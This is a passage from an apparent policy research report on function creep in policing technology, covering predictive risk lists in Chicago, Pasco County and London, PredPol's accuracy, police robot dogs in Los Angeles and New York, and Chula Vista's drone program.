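- Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list.

Homicides in Chicago fell after the pilot of the list began, but the decline was already under way. The researchers found similar drops when they ran their model with false start dates in the preceding months.

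Chicago police said the arrests happened because officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. If so, a list meant for choosing whom to warn had become a way to find people to investigate, without any open decision to approve the change. That fits the definition of function creep, but the evidence is thin. Staff had used their own intelligence to choose names, so people on the list may already have been under more suspicion than the weighting could account for.

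This version of the list also failed at its original job, though its developers later reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people on an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Better prediction did not solve the list's other problems. Community Resource Hub's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* summarizes the Inspector General's concerns, which included unreliable scores, poor training, weak control over who could see the data, and penalties that may have followed arrests without convictions. The department ended the list in November 2019. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, police had also used it to target gang members and their associates.

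### Two lists in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept two separate lists, which accounts of the program often treat as one. One ranked "prolific offenders" from police records and led to the repeated home visits that made the county notorious. The other used school and child-welfare records to flag children.

Sheriff Chris Nocco took office in 2011 and promised to reduce property crime by finding likely offenders before they acted. The Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* describes an algorithm that gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. Appearing in five or more police reports also raised a person's score, even as a witness or victim. Analysts then chose about 100 people by hand. The program drew in almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of them under 18, and deputies made more than 12,500 checks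 in five years.

Deputies visited the home of one 15-year-old at least 21 times in about four months. He had been arrested once, for stealing motorized bicycles, and already had a probation officer. They also fined families for missing house numbers and overgrown grass. A former deputy summed up the instruction as "make their lives miserable until they move or sue."

Of the 21 families the newspaper interviewed, a few welcomed the visits, including two adults who were having trouble with their teenagers. The sheriff's office said objective data reduced bias, and it cited a fall in burglary and theft. But property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and violent crime rose only in Pasco.

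Deputies who made the home visits were carrying out the program's purpose, so the problem was the purpose itself rather than function creep. Nocco described the practice as "bothering criminals" in 2012, and the office's manual called for offenders to feel pressure.

The children's list held 420 names, the Tampa Bay Times reported in November 2020. The office combined grades, attendance and discipline records with a state child-welfare database and its own files. A single D, three absences in a quarter or a history of abuse was enough to label a child "at risk". Florida had opened the welfare database to police so that they could investigate child abuse and find missing children. Using it to pick out possible future criminals was function creep because it put existing data to a new use.

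The school records are harder to judge, because the district's agreement let the sheriff's office use them for "official law enforcement purposes". The superintendent did not know about the list. The sheriff's office said deputies in schools used the list only to offer mentoring and resources, but its manual also encouraged them to look for signs of crime. In the summer of 2011, school officers made hundreds of home visits to at-risk children. They offered help but also asked about local crimes and arrested some children for breaking probation or curfew.

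Pasco County's two lists ended separately. The school board and the sheriff stopped school officers' access to student data in May 2021, after the US Department of Education opened an investigation. That March, four residents had sued over the home visits with help from the Institute for Justice, and the sheriff settled in December 2024, just before trial. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the institute, reports that the sheriff admitted deputies had violated the Constitution in three ways, by going beyond the ordinary permission to knock on a door, interfering with family relationships and denying due process. The sheriff promised never to revive the program, and the court kept the power to enforce that promise. A sheriffs' insurance fund paid the plaintiffs $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

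Secrecy had helped keep the program going. In May 2025, an appeals court ruled that the Pasco sheriff's office had improperly withheld records about the program, according to FlaglerLive's *Pasco Sheriff Ordered to Pay Legal Fees After Suppressing Public Records* (2025).

### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police built the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots. It listed people whom police believed to be in gangs and scored them on violence, weapons offenses and police intelligence. A red, amber or green label showed how much danger each person posed or faced. The force said the matrix was meant to reduce gang violence and protect people at risk of it, and that police shared information with other services so that they could help people leave gangs.

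Those other services included housing associations, schools, job centers and the border agency. Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws* describes one borough that emailed its whole list to everyone attending a meeting, and another that only showed it on a screen. Amnesty International found that 40 percent of the people listed had a harm score of zero.

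Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled on the Matrix in November 2018. According to the ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, the database had a valid purpose, but police used it unlawfully. They failed to separate victims from offenders and shared the data more widely than necessary. Local Government Lawyer reported that the ICO also found some boroughs kept informal lists of people removed from the Matrix and continued to monitor them. The ICO ordered the Met to fix these faults but did not ban the database.

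Sharing had serious consequences. *Escaping the Matrix* (Ffrench and Whitfield, 2024) cites a young man who lost a college place after the college learned he was listed, and a family who received a letter threatening eviction unless their son, who had been dead for more than a year, left his gang. Ffrench's organization, UNJUST, was a claimant in the case that led the Met to concede in 2022 that the Matrix had breached the right to private life.

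The tool's stated purpose never changed, but its data reached organizations that could use it to punish people instead of helping them. This is function creep through new recipients. Some sharing was planned from the start, so a rule that merely allowed "sharing with partners" would not have prevented this function creep.

It is uncertain whether the Matrix reduced violence. The Met followed 7,000 people and found that their recorded offenses rose before they were listed, fell sharply while they were on the Matrix and fell more slowly after removal. This is weak evidence because there was no comparison group. Police add people when their offending is at its worst, so many would probably have offended less afterwards anyway.

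The Met stopped using the Matrix in February 2024 and deleted its data a year later. Its replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people on their offenses and listed 1,413 people in March 2024, according to the Metropolitan Police. Ffrench and Whitfield remain critical because 67 percent of those listed are Black, but they acknowledge that inclusion is more systematic and time-limited and that police do not share the list with partner agencies.

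Criminal records are also put to new uses when no police scoring tool is involved. In *Criminal Data Function Creep*, Lageson (2026) studied the records of 104 New Jersey residents and found that companies reuse information made for processing court cases in background checks and risk scores, where people struggle to correct it.

### PredPol in Plainfield

PredPol kept its original purpose but mostly failed at it. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported there between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 predictions were right, a success rate below half a percent. The rate was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1 percent for burglary.

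The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the journalists made matches more likely by enlarging each box to 600 feet a side and counting the right type of crime there at any time in the shift. They excluded boxes that officers had visited, because a patrol might have prevented the crime.

The headline figure makes the software look worse than it was, however, because the software made about 80 predictions a day while Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the whole period. If each crime had matched one box, a perfect forecaster issuing that many predictions would have scored about 1.4 percent. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10 percent. That is still poor for a tool meant to direct officers.

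Plainfield's police rarely, if ever, used their predictive policing software. A captain said the department dropped it for that reason and because the money, $20,500 in the first year, could have gone elsewhere. In Elgin, Illinois, officers felt they already knew what the software predicted. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and its police chief blamed the pandemic's budget crisis, BuzzFeed News reported. An earlier city audit could not determine whether the forecasts worked.

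Results varied elsewhere. Saunders and colleagues describe two field trials of place forecasting. One, reported in a study that PredPol's developers co-wrote, found less crime than when human analysts chose the locations. The other found no reduction in property crime.

Geolitica, a predictive policing company, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own software for directing patrols, but said it had not bought the prediction code. Before it closed, Geolitica had begun selling departments tools for tracking where their officers patrolled. San Ramon, California, bought a version without automated predictions.

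### How old patrols shape new ones

Police records show where officers looked as well as where crime occurred. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of drug possession, but police patrol one twice as heavily and record twice as many offenses there. Software trained on those records will rank that neighborhood higher. If patrols follow the ranking, the next records will repeat the imbalance. If the top-ranked area gets all the extra patrols, the gap will grow.

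This loop should be strongest for offenses that officers discover themselves, and weaker for burglary or car theft, which police usually learn about from victims. Victims' reports are also uneven, because many crimes go unreported and some groups report more than others. Pasco's scoring rules could have created the same loop for individuals, since contact with deputies could lead to more police reports, which raised a person's score.

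The evidence that the feedback loop occurs in practice is incomplete. An earlier Markup investigation of 38 cities and counties found that PredPol's predictions fell disproportionately on poorer, Black and Latino neighborhoods. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. Plainfield's experience was not a test of the loop because its officers ignored the map.

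A robot could follow the map more closely than an officer would. Isaacs and colleagues imagine a future robot that enforces traffic laws wherever it predicts the most violations. If it learned from past enforcement, it would go where officers had already chosen to work. Software already lets police drones patrol pre-set routes, and a forecast could set those routes. Cameras that read plates or detect unusual behavior could then record far more offenses on each trip than an officer would, and add them to the data for the next forecast.

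Isaacs and colleagues also see a possible benefit in robots that treat every violation alike, because they would have less room for bias than an officer deciding whom to stop. That would help only if the robot's route were fair too, and an approval for "patrol" alone lets the department or its software choose the route.

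## What have police used ground robots for, and have the uses widened?

Police with four-legged robots have mostly sent them into armed standoffs and places that might hold explosives or dangerous chemicals, with an officer steering. Departments bought them for those jobs, and the published records show some small changes in use but no large shift to other jobs. In Los Angeles, some building searches stretch the city's announced list of uses. In New York, police bought equipment that their public rules did not mention and tested a patrol robot whose purpose was so broad that almost any use would fit it.

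### What a legged robot can do

Most of these records concern Spot, a robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics. It is about the size of a German shepherd, weighs about 70 pounds and walks at up to 3.5 miles per hour. It can climb stairs, crawl, cross rubble and get up after a fall, while the wheeled and tracked robots that bomb squads have used since the 1980s can catch on clothes and debris. Kelly (2025), in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, quotes a Massachusetts trooper who said Spot's battery lasts about an hour and a half, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a drone's.

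Much of what Spot can do depends on its attachments. The two that New York's police bought in 2023 each have an arm just over three feet long, ending in a gripper that can lift about 24 pounds, drag 55 pounds and open doors. A camera in the gripper can look around corners. The robots also carry microphones, a loudspeaker, and ordinary and thermal cameras with a 360-degree view. The department also bought a gas detector and a laser scanner that builds a 3D model of a room.

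Massachusetts troopers found that the robot had trouble in tall grass, and in Los Angeles a fault in the gripper camera stopped it from opening a second door. Its user guide lists stairs, slippery floors and loss of signal among the causes of falls, and requires bystanders to stay at least two meters away.

### How much the operator does

An operator steers Spot with a tablet that looks like a video game controller and watches live video from its cameras. The robot uses its own sensors for navigation and mapping. An operator can also teach Spot a route to walk alone. Factories and utilities use these routes to check equipment and look for gas leaks. Law professor Ryan Calo told Kelly that few drones can do this reliably indoors.

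Police practice is much closer to remote control than to autonomy. The New York Police Department's current policy for Spot and two tracked robots, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), requires an operator to stay at the scene and keep continuous control. The operator also directs each movement of Spot's arm, although Boston Dynamics advertises that the arm can open doors semi-autonomously.

In New York, a rule limits the robot's autonomy, because the hardware already allows more. According to Boston Dynamics' earlier advertising, the version of Spot that the city bought in 2023 came with unlimited use of the route-walking feature. A department could therefore go from steering the robot into a scene to sending it on unattended rounds without buying another one. Promotional videos, however, can make Spot seem more capable than it is. It became famous for dancing to "Uptown Funk", but in late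 2025 Boston Dynamics was still working on how well it handles objects outside the conditions of such videos.

### How many police teams have one

In November 2025 Boston Dynamics told Bloomberg that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using its Spot robot, and that police interest had surged over the previous two years. SWAT (special weapons and tactics) teams handle armed standoffs and other high-risk operations. Houston's police had three Spots and the Massachusetts State Police had two. About 2,000 were in service worldwide, roughly double the number in 2022, mostly with industrial customers.

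That count leaves out the tracked, wheeled and throwable robots that many more departments own. San Francisco's police have 17 ground robots, according to the department's *AB481 Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 2025 they deployed only the throwable ones, seven times, during high-risk operations and search warrants. They used the rest only for training.

Mission Local, citing the maker's website, reported that police in the Netherlands and Australia use Spot to check for explosives and investigate drug laboratories. Italy's national police also have the robot.

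### The Massachusetts loan and the Barnstable standoff

The Massachusetts State Police were the first American police agency to use Spot, according to WBUR (2019). Their bomb squad borrowed one from August to November 2019. State police called it a "mobile remote observation device". *Robotic dogs have been put to work*, a Washington Post story in The Nation Thailand, reported that the loan was meant to test the robot in police work, particularly to inspect dangerous places that might contain suspects or explosives, according to records obtained by the ACLU of Massachusetts. During the loan, troopers took it on two real calls, to look at a suspicious briefcase and to watch a barricaded suspect, WUWM (2019) reported.

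The state police bought their own Spot in 2020 and another in 2022. In 2024 one helped assess a chemical accident at a middle school. The bomb squad now uses Spot to support SWAT teams as well as on bomb calls. The loan papers mentioned suspects from the start, so the SWAT work is not clearly an expansion of the robot's original purpose.

The best evidence of benefit also comes from Massachusetts. On March 6, 2024, a man in Barnstable fired a rifle at officers and barricaded himself in a house. Bomb squad troopers sent in two tracked robots and a Spot they called Roscoe, according to the Massachusetts State Police's *MSP Robot Dog 'Roscoe' Takes Bullets for His Human Law Enforcement Partners* (2024). The man knocked Roscoe over and went upstairs. The robot righted itself and followed him. He knocked it down again and raised his rifle, and the operators lost contact. He also shot at another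 of the squad's robots. CBS News reported that police then pumped in tear gas and the man surrendered, with nobody hurt. Troopers found that he had shot Roscoe three times.

State police told Newsday that sending in the robot "may have prevented a police officer from being involved in an exchange of gunfire". That is uncertain, because officers could have waited outside or used only the tracked robots. But someone had to locate the gunman, and he fired at robots. The case is stronger evidence for sending robots into houses than for using legged robots in particular, since he also shot at a tracked robot, although Roscoe's legs let it follow him up the stairs.

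### Eight uses in Los Angeles

Los Angeles has the most detailed public record. On May 23, 2023, the city council voted 8–4 to accept a Spot robot as a donation from a police charity. ABC7's *LAPD 'robot dog'* (2023) gives the price as $277,917. The same day, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) published its limits on the robot's use in *“QUGV” Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (2023). The department said it would use the robot in seven situations: active shooters, possible explosives, hostage-taking, natural disasters, hazardous materials, search and rescue, and barricaded suspects. It said it would not fit the robot with weapons or face recognition, or use it for routine patrol or covert surveillance.

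Each use of the LAPD's robot dog needs approval from the incident commander and from the head of the counterterrorism bureau or a deputy. The council also required public reports, which together with news coverage describe eight uses between August 2023 and June 2025. NBC Los Angeles' *LAPD reports 2 more uses of its robotic dog* covers the first three, KNX News' *When is the LAPD robot dog deployed?* covers the fourth, and the department's own *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025) covers the last four.

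| Date | Incident | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Standoff with a man who appeared to have a rifle | Dragged the rifle away during negotiations |
| October 17, 2023 | Man who had fired into his neighbors' apartment | Sent video from the hallway |
| November 8, 2023 | Man on a bus with an apparent gun | Formed a barrier between him and the weapon |
| January 2024 | Reported burglary in progress | Searched a two-story house; located a shotgun but no suspects |
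| September 2, 2024 | Search warrant after a police shooting | Opened a door and searched the yard and several rooms; officers later found nobody |
| December 21, 2024 | Man suspected of an assault with a sword | Searched a neighbor's apartment, where he came out from hiding |
| February 11, 2025 | Armed man in a shed | Searched around the shed and kept him in view until he fled |
| March 27, 2025 | Gunman in an apartment, by then in custody | Checked the way in before officers searched |

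According to L.A. TACO's *LAPD SWAT Deploys Robot Police Dog During Standoff* (2023), the weapon on the bus turned out to be a BB gun, and the man had reportedly fallen asleep. Police did not know that when they sent the robot in. They used it to keep their distance from a man they believed to be armed, which is what they had told the council it was for.

Three of the eight uses are harder to match to the 2023 list. In January 2024, September 2024 and March 2025, the robot searched buildings for people who might have been inside, and no suspect was there. The closest item on the list is "barricaded suspects", which is how the LAPD labeled the September search, although officers were serving a warrant. The 2025 report also describes the approved uses more loosely than the announcement did, as "specific incidents, including high-risk incidents that met SWAT's deployment criteria". Serving high-risk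 warrants is part of SWAT's ordinary work. The looser wording may come from the order the department issued a week after the council vote, in which case the rules were looser than the announcement from the beginning.

This is at most the early stage of function creep. A building that may contain a gunman poses much the same danger as one that certainly does, senior officers approved every use, and the department reported them. But a list of seven emergencies is turning into a general permission to do what SWAT does, without a council vote. The council could settle this with one sentence that either adds building searches to the list or excludes them.

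Oversight has also loosened slightly. In September 2024 the council cut the reports from four a year to two. According to the 2023 announcement, police would record and archive any evidence the robot's cameras captured, but in February 2025 the operator made no recording with the robot, though his body camera recorded the incident. The LAPD nevertheless concluded that all four uses that year "adhered to all established protocols and procedures", and the civilian Board of Police Commissioners approved the report.

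The robot dog has had real but small benefits in Los Angeles. It moved a rifle out of reach and searched a cluttered apartment where a suspect was hiding under a pile of belongings. A 2026 report by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, *Review of the Los Angeles Police Department Special Weapons and Tactics Operations*, found that SWAT uses notably little force, and credited its negotiators and equipment such as drones and armored vehicles. The robot dog can't explain much of that record, because SWAT responds to more than 150 incidents a year and used the robot at four.

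### New York's withdrawal and return

New York police leased a Spot robot dog in 2020 and named it Digidog. They took it to an apparent hostage-taking in the Bronx, according to *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing* (Pusic and Garon, 2024). In April 2021 residents filmed it at another police operation, where police said it played no active part. The backlash led the department to end its $94,000 contract about three months early. The mayor's office called the robot "creepy" and "alienating".

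Even the number of uses is uncertain. A deputy commissioner said the department had used the robot six times in a little under a year, according to Gizmodo's *NYPD was forced to abandon ‘digidog’*. The police later told the city's inspector general that there had been five deployments up to 2024, only three of them with the first robot. The totals may differ because only one includes times when the robot stayed in the truck, but it is impossible to tell whether uses have grown without a consistent way of counting them.

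A new mayor brought Digidog back in April 2023 with two robots that the city bought for $750,000 in forfeited assets. A week later the fire department used a Digidog at a collapsed parking garage in Manhattan, and that July the police used one inside a home. Boston Dynamics advises against using the robot in homes, partly because it can injure untrained people nearby, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), and almost every standoff in an apartment involves that risk.

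The public use policy that covered the robots described cameras for observing dangerous places from a distance. It did not mention the 3D scanner, the gas detector or the arm, which can open a door and move a bag. The inspector general concluded that this equipment allowed uses the department had never disclosed. New equipment makes function creep possible, but creep occurs only when someone uses the equipment for a new purpose. By May 2024 the police had not deployed the robot with the gas detector.

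In February 2026 the department published a separate policy for its tactical robots. It bans surveillance, routine patrol, traffic enforcement, crowd control and weapons. It permits use in rescues, hostage-takings, standoffs, hazardous-material incidents, counterterrorism and searches for evidence in inaccessible places. The department says it does not seek court authorization because it uses the robots only in emergencies, but a search for evidence can take place long after an emergency has ended.

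The New York policy also states that police do not keep any video, sound or sensor data from the robots. This removes one route to function creep, the later reuse of footage, but leaves outsiders with only the department's log of dates, places and purposes. Los Angeles promised to keep footage, which investigators can check but police could later use for other purposes.

### Robots on patrol and in public health

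New York also tested a robot on routine patrols rather than in emergencies. The K5, made by the American company Knightscope, is a wheeled robot that weighs nearly 400 pounds and stands just over five feet tall. From September 2023, it followed a set route in the Times Square subway station between midnight and 6 a.m., recording video. Passengers could press a button on it to speak to a live person. The K5 was the most autonomous machine in these records, but an officer accompanied it throughout.

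New York's mayor announced a two-month trial of the K5 robot. The pilot lasted more than four months, within the seven allowed by a 2023 addition to the police department's policy. NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023) states that the pilot's purpose was to "provide additional public safety resources and help deter crime". That is hardly narrower than "public safety", so nobody can test the pilot for function creep. The inspector general asked for records of the results but received only a deployment plan dated two weeks after the pilot began, and could not determine whether police had followed their own policy. The department has said it has no plans to use the K5 again.

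In Honolulu, police used a Spot robot to screen homeless people for COVID-19 symptoms, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. Whether that was function creep depends on the terms of the purchase. If the city bought the robot for pandemic work, screening was its authorized purpose, and using it later in standoffs would be function creep. If the city bought it for tactical work, the screening was itself function creep, because police used the robot for a health task on people not suspected of a crime. In either case, the screening was temporary, and the robot could stay in service after it ended.

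Chinese authorities went further in the spring of 2022, during the lockdown of Shanghai's 25 million residents. Robot dogs patrolled streets and apartment corridors, Pusic and Garon write, broadcasting orders to stay inside, wash hands and report for compulsory testing. The robots were enforcing an openly imposed lockdown, so this use did not depart from its purpose. Los Angeles and New York have similar legged robots, but their rules forbid using them for this kind of routine patrol and control of the public.

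A planned expansion stalled in Dubai. In 2018 the police displayed a prototype robot dog for guarding homes and embassies. Its developer hoped to add face recognition and drug detection, and to extend its use to whole communities. Six years later, a police officer said the force was still researching the idea because robots could not yet match real police dogs. The force had put cameras on its real dogs instead.

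| Robot | Authorized purpose | Recorded uses | Departure from the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, Massachusetts, 2019 loan | Testing for police work, especially inspection of dangerous places | Suspicious briefcase; barricaded suspect | No |
| Spot, Los Angeles, 2023–2025 | Seven kinds of emergency | Five encounters with suspects believed armed or violent; three searches of buildings with no suspect inside | Mostly no; the searches are borderline |
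| Digidog, New York, 2020–2024 | Observing dangerous places from a distance | Standoffs; entry into a home; garage collapse (fire department) | No clear one; attachments went beyond the published description |
| K5, New York, 2023–2024 | Extra public safety resources and deterring crime | Night patrol of one subway station | Impossible to tell |
| Spot, Honolulu, during the pandemic | Unclear | Screening homeless people for COVID-19 symptoms | Depends on the terms of purchase |
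| Robot dogs, Shanghai, 2022 | Enforcing the lockdown | Patrols and broadcast orders | No |

These records have gaps. Police departments wrote most of them, and the most detailed come from the city whose council demanded reports. A department that isn't required to publish how it uses its robots could have widened those uses without appearing in the table.

### What each use costs

The Los Angeles robot cost $277,917 and is known to have been used eight times, which comes to about $34,700 a use. This rough figure leaves out training, repairs and officers' time, and any uses between April and June 2024 or after June 2025 would lower it.

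A ninth use would bring the average cost per use down to about $30,900, and would cost the department little more than a battery charge and an operator's shift. If SWAT had sent the robot to 150 incidents in one year, the average would have been under $1,900. A police chief who has to defend the purchase therefore has a reason to find more work for the robot, and the easiest to find is slightly outside the original list, such as another warrant, a routine building search or a patrol. Real calls also give operators the practice they need.

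Pusic and Garon draw a different conclusion from the same costs, arguing that bomb scares and hostage-takings are too rare to justify buying expensive robots on a large scale. Robin Murphy, a robotics expert at Texas A&M University, also told Kelly that the question is whether the extra mobility is worth the price and complexity. But cost per use can mislead. A fire extinguisher may be worth having even if nobody uses it for ten years, and a rarely used robot could be worth having if it takes three rifle rounds in place of an officer.

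The arithmetic shows an incentive but does not prove that anyone acted on it. In Los Angeles the incentive is probably weaker than the figures suggest, because a charity paid for the robot. The LAPD reported four uses in the robot's first year and four in the year to June 2025, so its price has not led to more use. San Francisco left most of its ground robots in training rooms. The three building searches are the only sign that police are widening the robots' uses, and officers' safety explains those searches at least as well as cost does.

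## What do police drone programs show about robots in daily use?

Police use drones far more than any other kind of robot, so drones are the closest precedent for what might happen if ground robots became routine. Los Angeles police are known to have used their robot dog eight times in about two years, while police in Chula Vista, a city between San Diego and the Mexican border, fly drones more than 200 times a month. Drone use is also better documented. Chula Vista publishes a map and a short explanation of each flight, which lets outsiders compare what the drones do with what the department promised.

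About 1,500 American police and sheriff's departments were flying drones by late 2024, 150 percent more than in 2018, according to Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025). A growing number send them to emergency calls, a practice called drone as first responder. Tucson's police and fire departments began doing this in December 2026 and expect a drone to arrive in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026).

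### How a drone answers a call

Police have traditionally carried drones in patrol cars. An officer at the scene launches one and steers it by hand during a search or SWAT operation, as CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder* describes. In a first-responder program, the drone sits on a roof, and its operator may be miles from the scene.

1. Someone calls 911. Software called Live911 streams the call to the operator, who can launch a drone before a dispatcher has sent anyone. In Chula Vista the operator is an experienced police officer, who decides whether to launch and also takes requests from officers on the street.
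2. The drone flies to the address. In Everett, Washington, the operator clicks a button and software flies the route at 50 miles per hour. The operator watches the screen and keeps the camera pointed at the horizon.
3. The operator looks for the person or problem, streams video to officers' phones and tells them what to expect.
4. The operator may decide that nobody needs to go, sometimes after phoning the caller.
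5. The drone returns to its roof and the department stores the video. Chula Vista deletes some recordings after 30 days and keeps others for up to three years.

The newer systems therefore sit at supervisory control on the scale of autonomy.

### Chula Vista's purpose and results

Chula Vista police first flew drones in the summer of 2017, to support tactical operations. On October 22, 2018, they began sending them from the roof of police headquarters to 911 calls and other reports of emergencies, becoming the first American department to do so. Chula Vista Police Department's *Drone Program* records that a committee had studied the idea since 2015 and that the department discussed its plan in public forums. The department's written policy bans general surveillance and general patrol, and few police robots have had such a clear authorized purpose.

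Early results were good. Drones reached the most urgent calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for officers on the ground, and the next most urgent in 6.2 minutes, compared with 10.5, according to the magazine Western City. Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020) reports that drones settled 589 of about 2,500 calls, nearly a quarter, without a patrol car.

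Besides arriving quickly, drones can correct mistaken reports. In 2019 witnesses reported a man waving a gun. A drone arrived in about 90 seconds, and its operator saw the man light a cigarette with the object and told officers before they approached him. In October 2023 a drone found a burning car after callers had given the wrong location, and officers pulled the driver out moments before flames engulfed it.

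The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) announced that by May 8, 2026, its drones had flown 25,000 missions, helped in 4,138 arrests and spared officers 4,629 trips. Subtracting the running totals that the City of Chula Vista published in July 2024, at around the 20,000th mission, shows a change that isn't visible in the totals alone.

| Period | Flights or calls (approximate) | Helped in an arrest | Spared officers a trip |
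|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 to about 2020 | 2,500 | 322 (13%) | 589 (24%) |
| About 2020 to July 2024 | 17,500 | 2,513 (14%) | 3,747 (21%) |
| July 2024 to May 2026 | 5,000 | 1,303 (26%) | 293 (6%) |

Since mid-2024 the drones have seldom saved officers a trip, and the share of flights that helped in an arrest has nearly doubled. The department may have changed how it counts. It may also have changed which calls it answers. A sergeant quoted in Government Technology's *Drone Cops* said the department had "trimmed down" its calls because of privacy concerns. The calls it is most likely to have cut are disturbances, suspicious persons and welfare checks, which drones most often settle without an officer. Either way, arrests and saved trips both fit the stated purpose, so this is not function creep. But the program now offers less to anyone who supported it mainly as relief for busy patrol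 officers.

Chula Vista's drones also fly less often than they did, which shows that daily use of a robot does not have to grow. They made about 360 flights a month between March 2022 and July 2024, and have made about 230 a month since then.

### What the flight logs reveal

WIRED analyzed 10,000 Chula Vista police drone flights from July 2021 to September 2023 and found that about one in ten could not be tied to a specific call, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). The other flights responded to calls ranging from homicides to noise complaints.

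The flights not tied to a call are the strongest hint of function creep in the program, because the department had told the public that its drones answer calls. They are not proof, because staff enter some of the flight data by hand and the department concedes that it may contain errors. Officers can also request a drone, and the department uses drones in criminal investigations, which need not begin with a 911 call. The label "unknown problem", which the department has since begun to replace, also caused confusion. Residents took it to mean that nothing much had happened, but dispatchers use it when, for example, a caller only screams.

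The policy allows drone flights to noise complaints because a resident has called the police. It limits what can start a flight but leaves the operator to judge how serious the call is. The public may therefore accept drones for serious calls and then see them sent to trivial ones.

Drones spent far more time over poorer residents. Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times* cites WIRED's findings that a typical block on the working-class, largely immigrant west side had drones overhead ten times longer than a typical block on the east side, and that each flight potentially exposed about 4,700 residents to the camera. Calls explain part of this gap. The west side covers about 30 percent of the city but produces about 70 percent of its priority calls, more than five times as many for its area as the east side. But residents under the flight paths had not called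 the police, and more of them live on the west side too.

Two other uses fit the program's purpose less clearly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, police flew drones over homeless encampments to broadcast public health announcements. Nobody had reported an emergency, so this was a new task, although apparently a brief one. In February 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the department to fly in previously restricted airspace. The FAA's decision was about whether the drones could fly there safely. The department also began drone operations at the city's amphitheater as "an additional layer of safety" for concerts and other large events. Sending drones there only in response to calls would not change how they are used, but keeping them over the crowd throughout a concert would be close to the general surveillance the policy forbids.

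### Four years for one month of video

A flight log gives the drone's path and the police's reason for sending it, but only the video shows what the camera recorded. In April 2021 Arturo Castañares, publisher of the newspaper La Prensa San Diego, asked for all the drone footage from the previous month except footage connected with pending investigations. The city refused. It argued that every call is a possible crime until officers find otherwise, and that every video was therefore an exempt record of an investigation. In a sworn statement, a retired police captain said the department used drones "to investigate calls for service, and no more".

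A trial judge agreed with the city, but an appeals court overturned the decision in December 2023. The California Court of Appeal's *Arturo Castañares v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2023) requires police to classify each video by the call behind it. Police may withhold footage that belongs to a case file, and footage of a check on a possible crime even if they never opened a file. Footage of a purely factual inquiry, such as a report of a mountain lion, a water leak or a stranded driver, is not automatically exempt from release. The ruling rejected the city's argument that a drone's ordinary work is always a criminal investigation, and the California Supreme Court declined to hear the city's appeal in April 2024, according to Best Best & Krieger's *California Supreme Court Denies Petition for Review in Police Drone Footage Case*.

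The city then classified 298 videos as parts of case files, more than 50 as checks on possible crimes and seven as factual inquiries, but still argued for withholding all of them. Castañares disputed 37. The judge watched them and in May 2025 ordered the city to release 25, including 18 that the city had labeled as checks on possible crimes. According to La Prensa San Diego's *LPSD Publisher Wins Lawsuit Over Police Drone Videos* (2025), an account by the winning side, the judge ruled that several had been "improvidently designated as investigatory". In August 2025 the state's highest court again declined to hear the city's case, and a judge later awarded the publisher's lawyer $499,114, according to La Prensa San Diego's *CV Ordered to Pay $500K to LPSD Lawyers in Drone Case*.

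The newspaper describes two of the 25 released videos, both uneventful. In one, a drone looks for a car fire and finds none, and in the other it looks for a crashed Jeep. Neither shows any sign of function creep, but the 25 videos were chosen because no investigation was involved, so they could hardly rule it out. The labels police give their flights matter more, because a judge who watched the footage rejected the police description of the flight's purpose in 18 of the 30 disputed checks for crime. Logs that police write themselves are therefore an imperfect guide to purpose.

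The city's privacy argument had merit. The court accepted that drones on their way to a call may film pool parties and sunbathers in private yards. A city manager estimated that blurring one month of video, more than 91 hours, would take 229 working days. Outsiders could use the recordings to uncover misuse of the drones, but the recordings also intrude on the privacy of the people in them.

### The randomized trial

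Most evidence that drones speed up police work comes from departments and manufacturers. Scott Mourtgos, the criminologist who co-wrote the working paper on plate readers and car theft, led what is believed to be the first randomized trial of drones as first responders. He was a police officer for 20 years and takes no money from drone makers or police departments. He explained in South Seattle Emerald's *The Roundup* that one of the two participating departments randomly chose which calls got a drone, and the other randomly chose the days drones were available.

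Response times fell in both. They also fell for calls in the drone area that only a patrol officer answered, which suggests that the drones freed officers for other work.

University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* reports that the police department in Montgomery County, Maryland, one of those Mourtgos worked with, deployed drones 652 times between December 2025 and April 2026.

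- The median drone arrived 4.6 minutes after the call, against 12.3 minutes for patrol officers.
- Almost half the drones arrived before a dispatcher had sent an officer.
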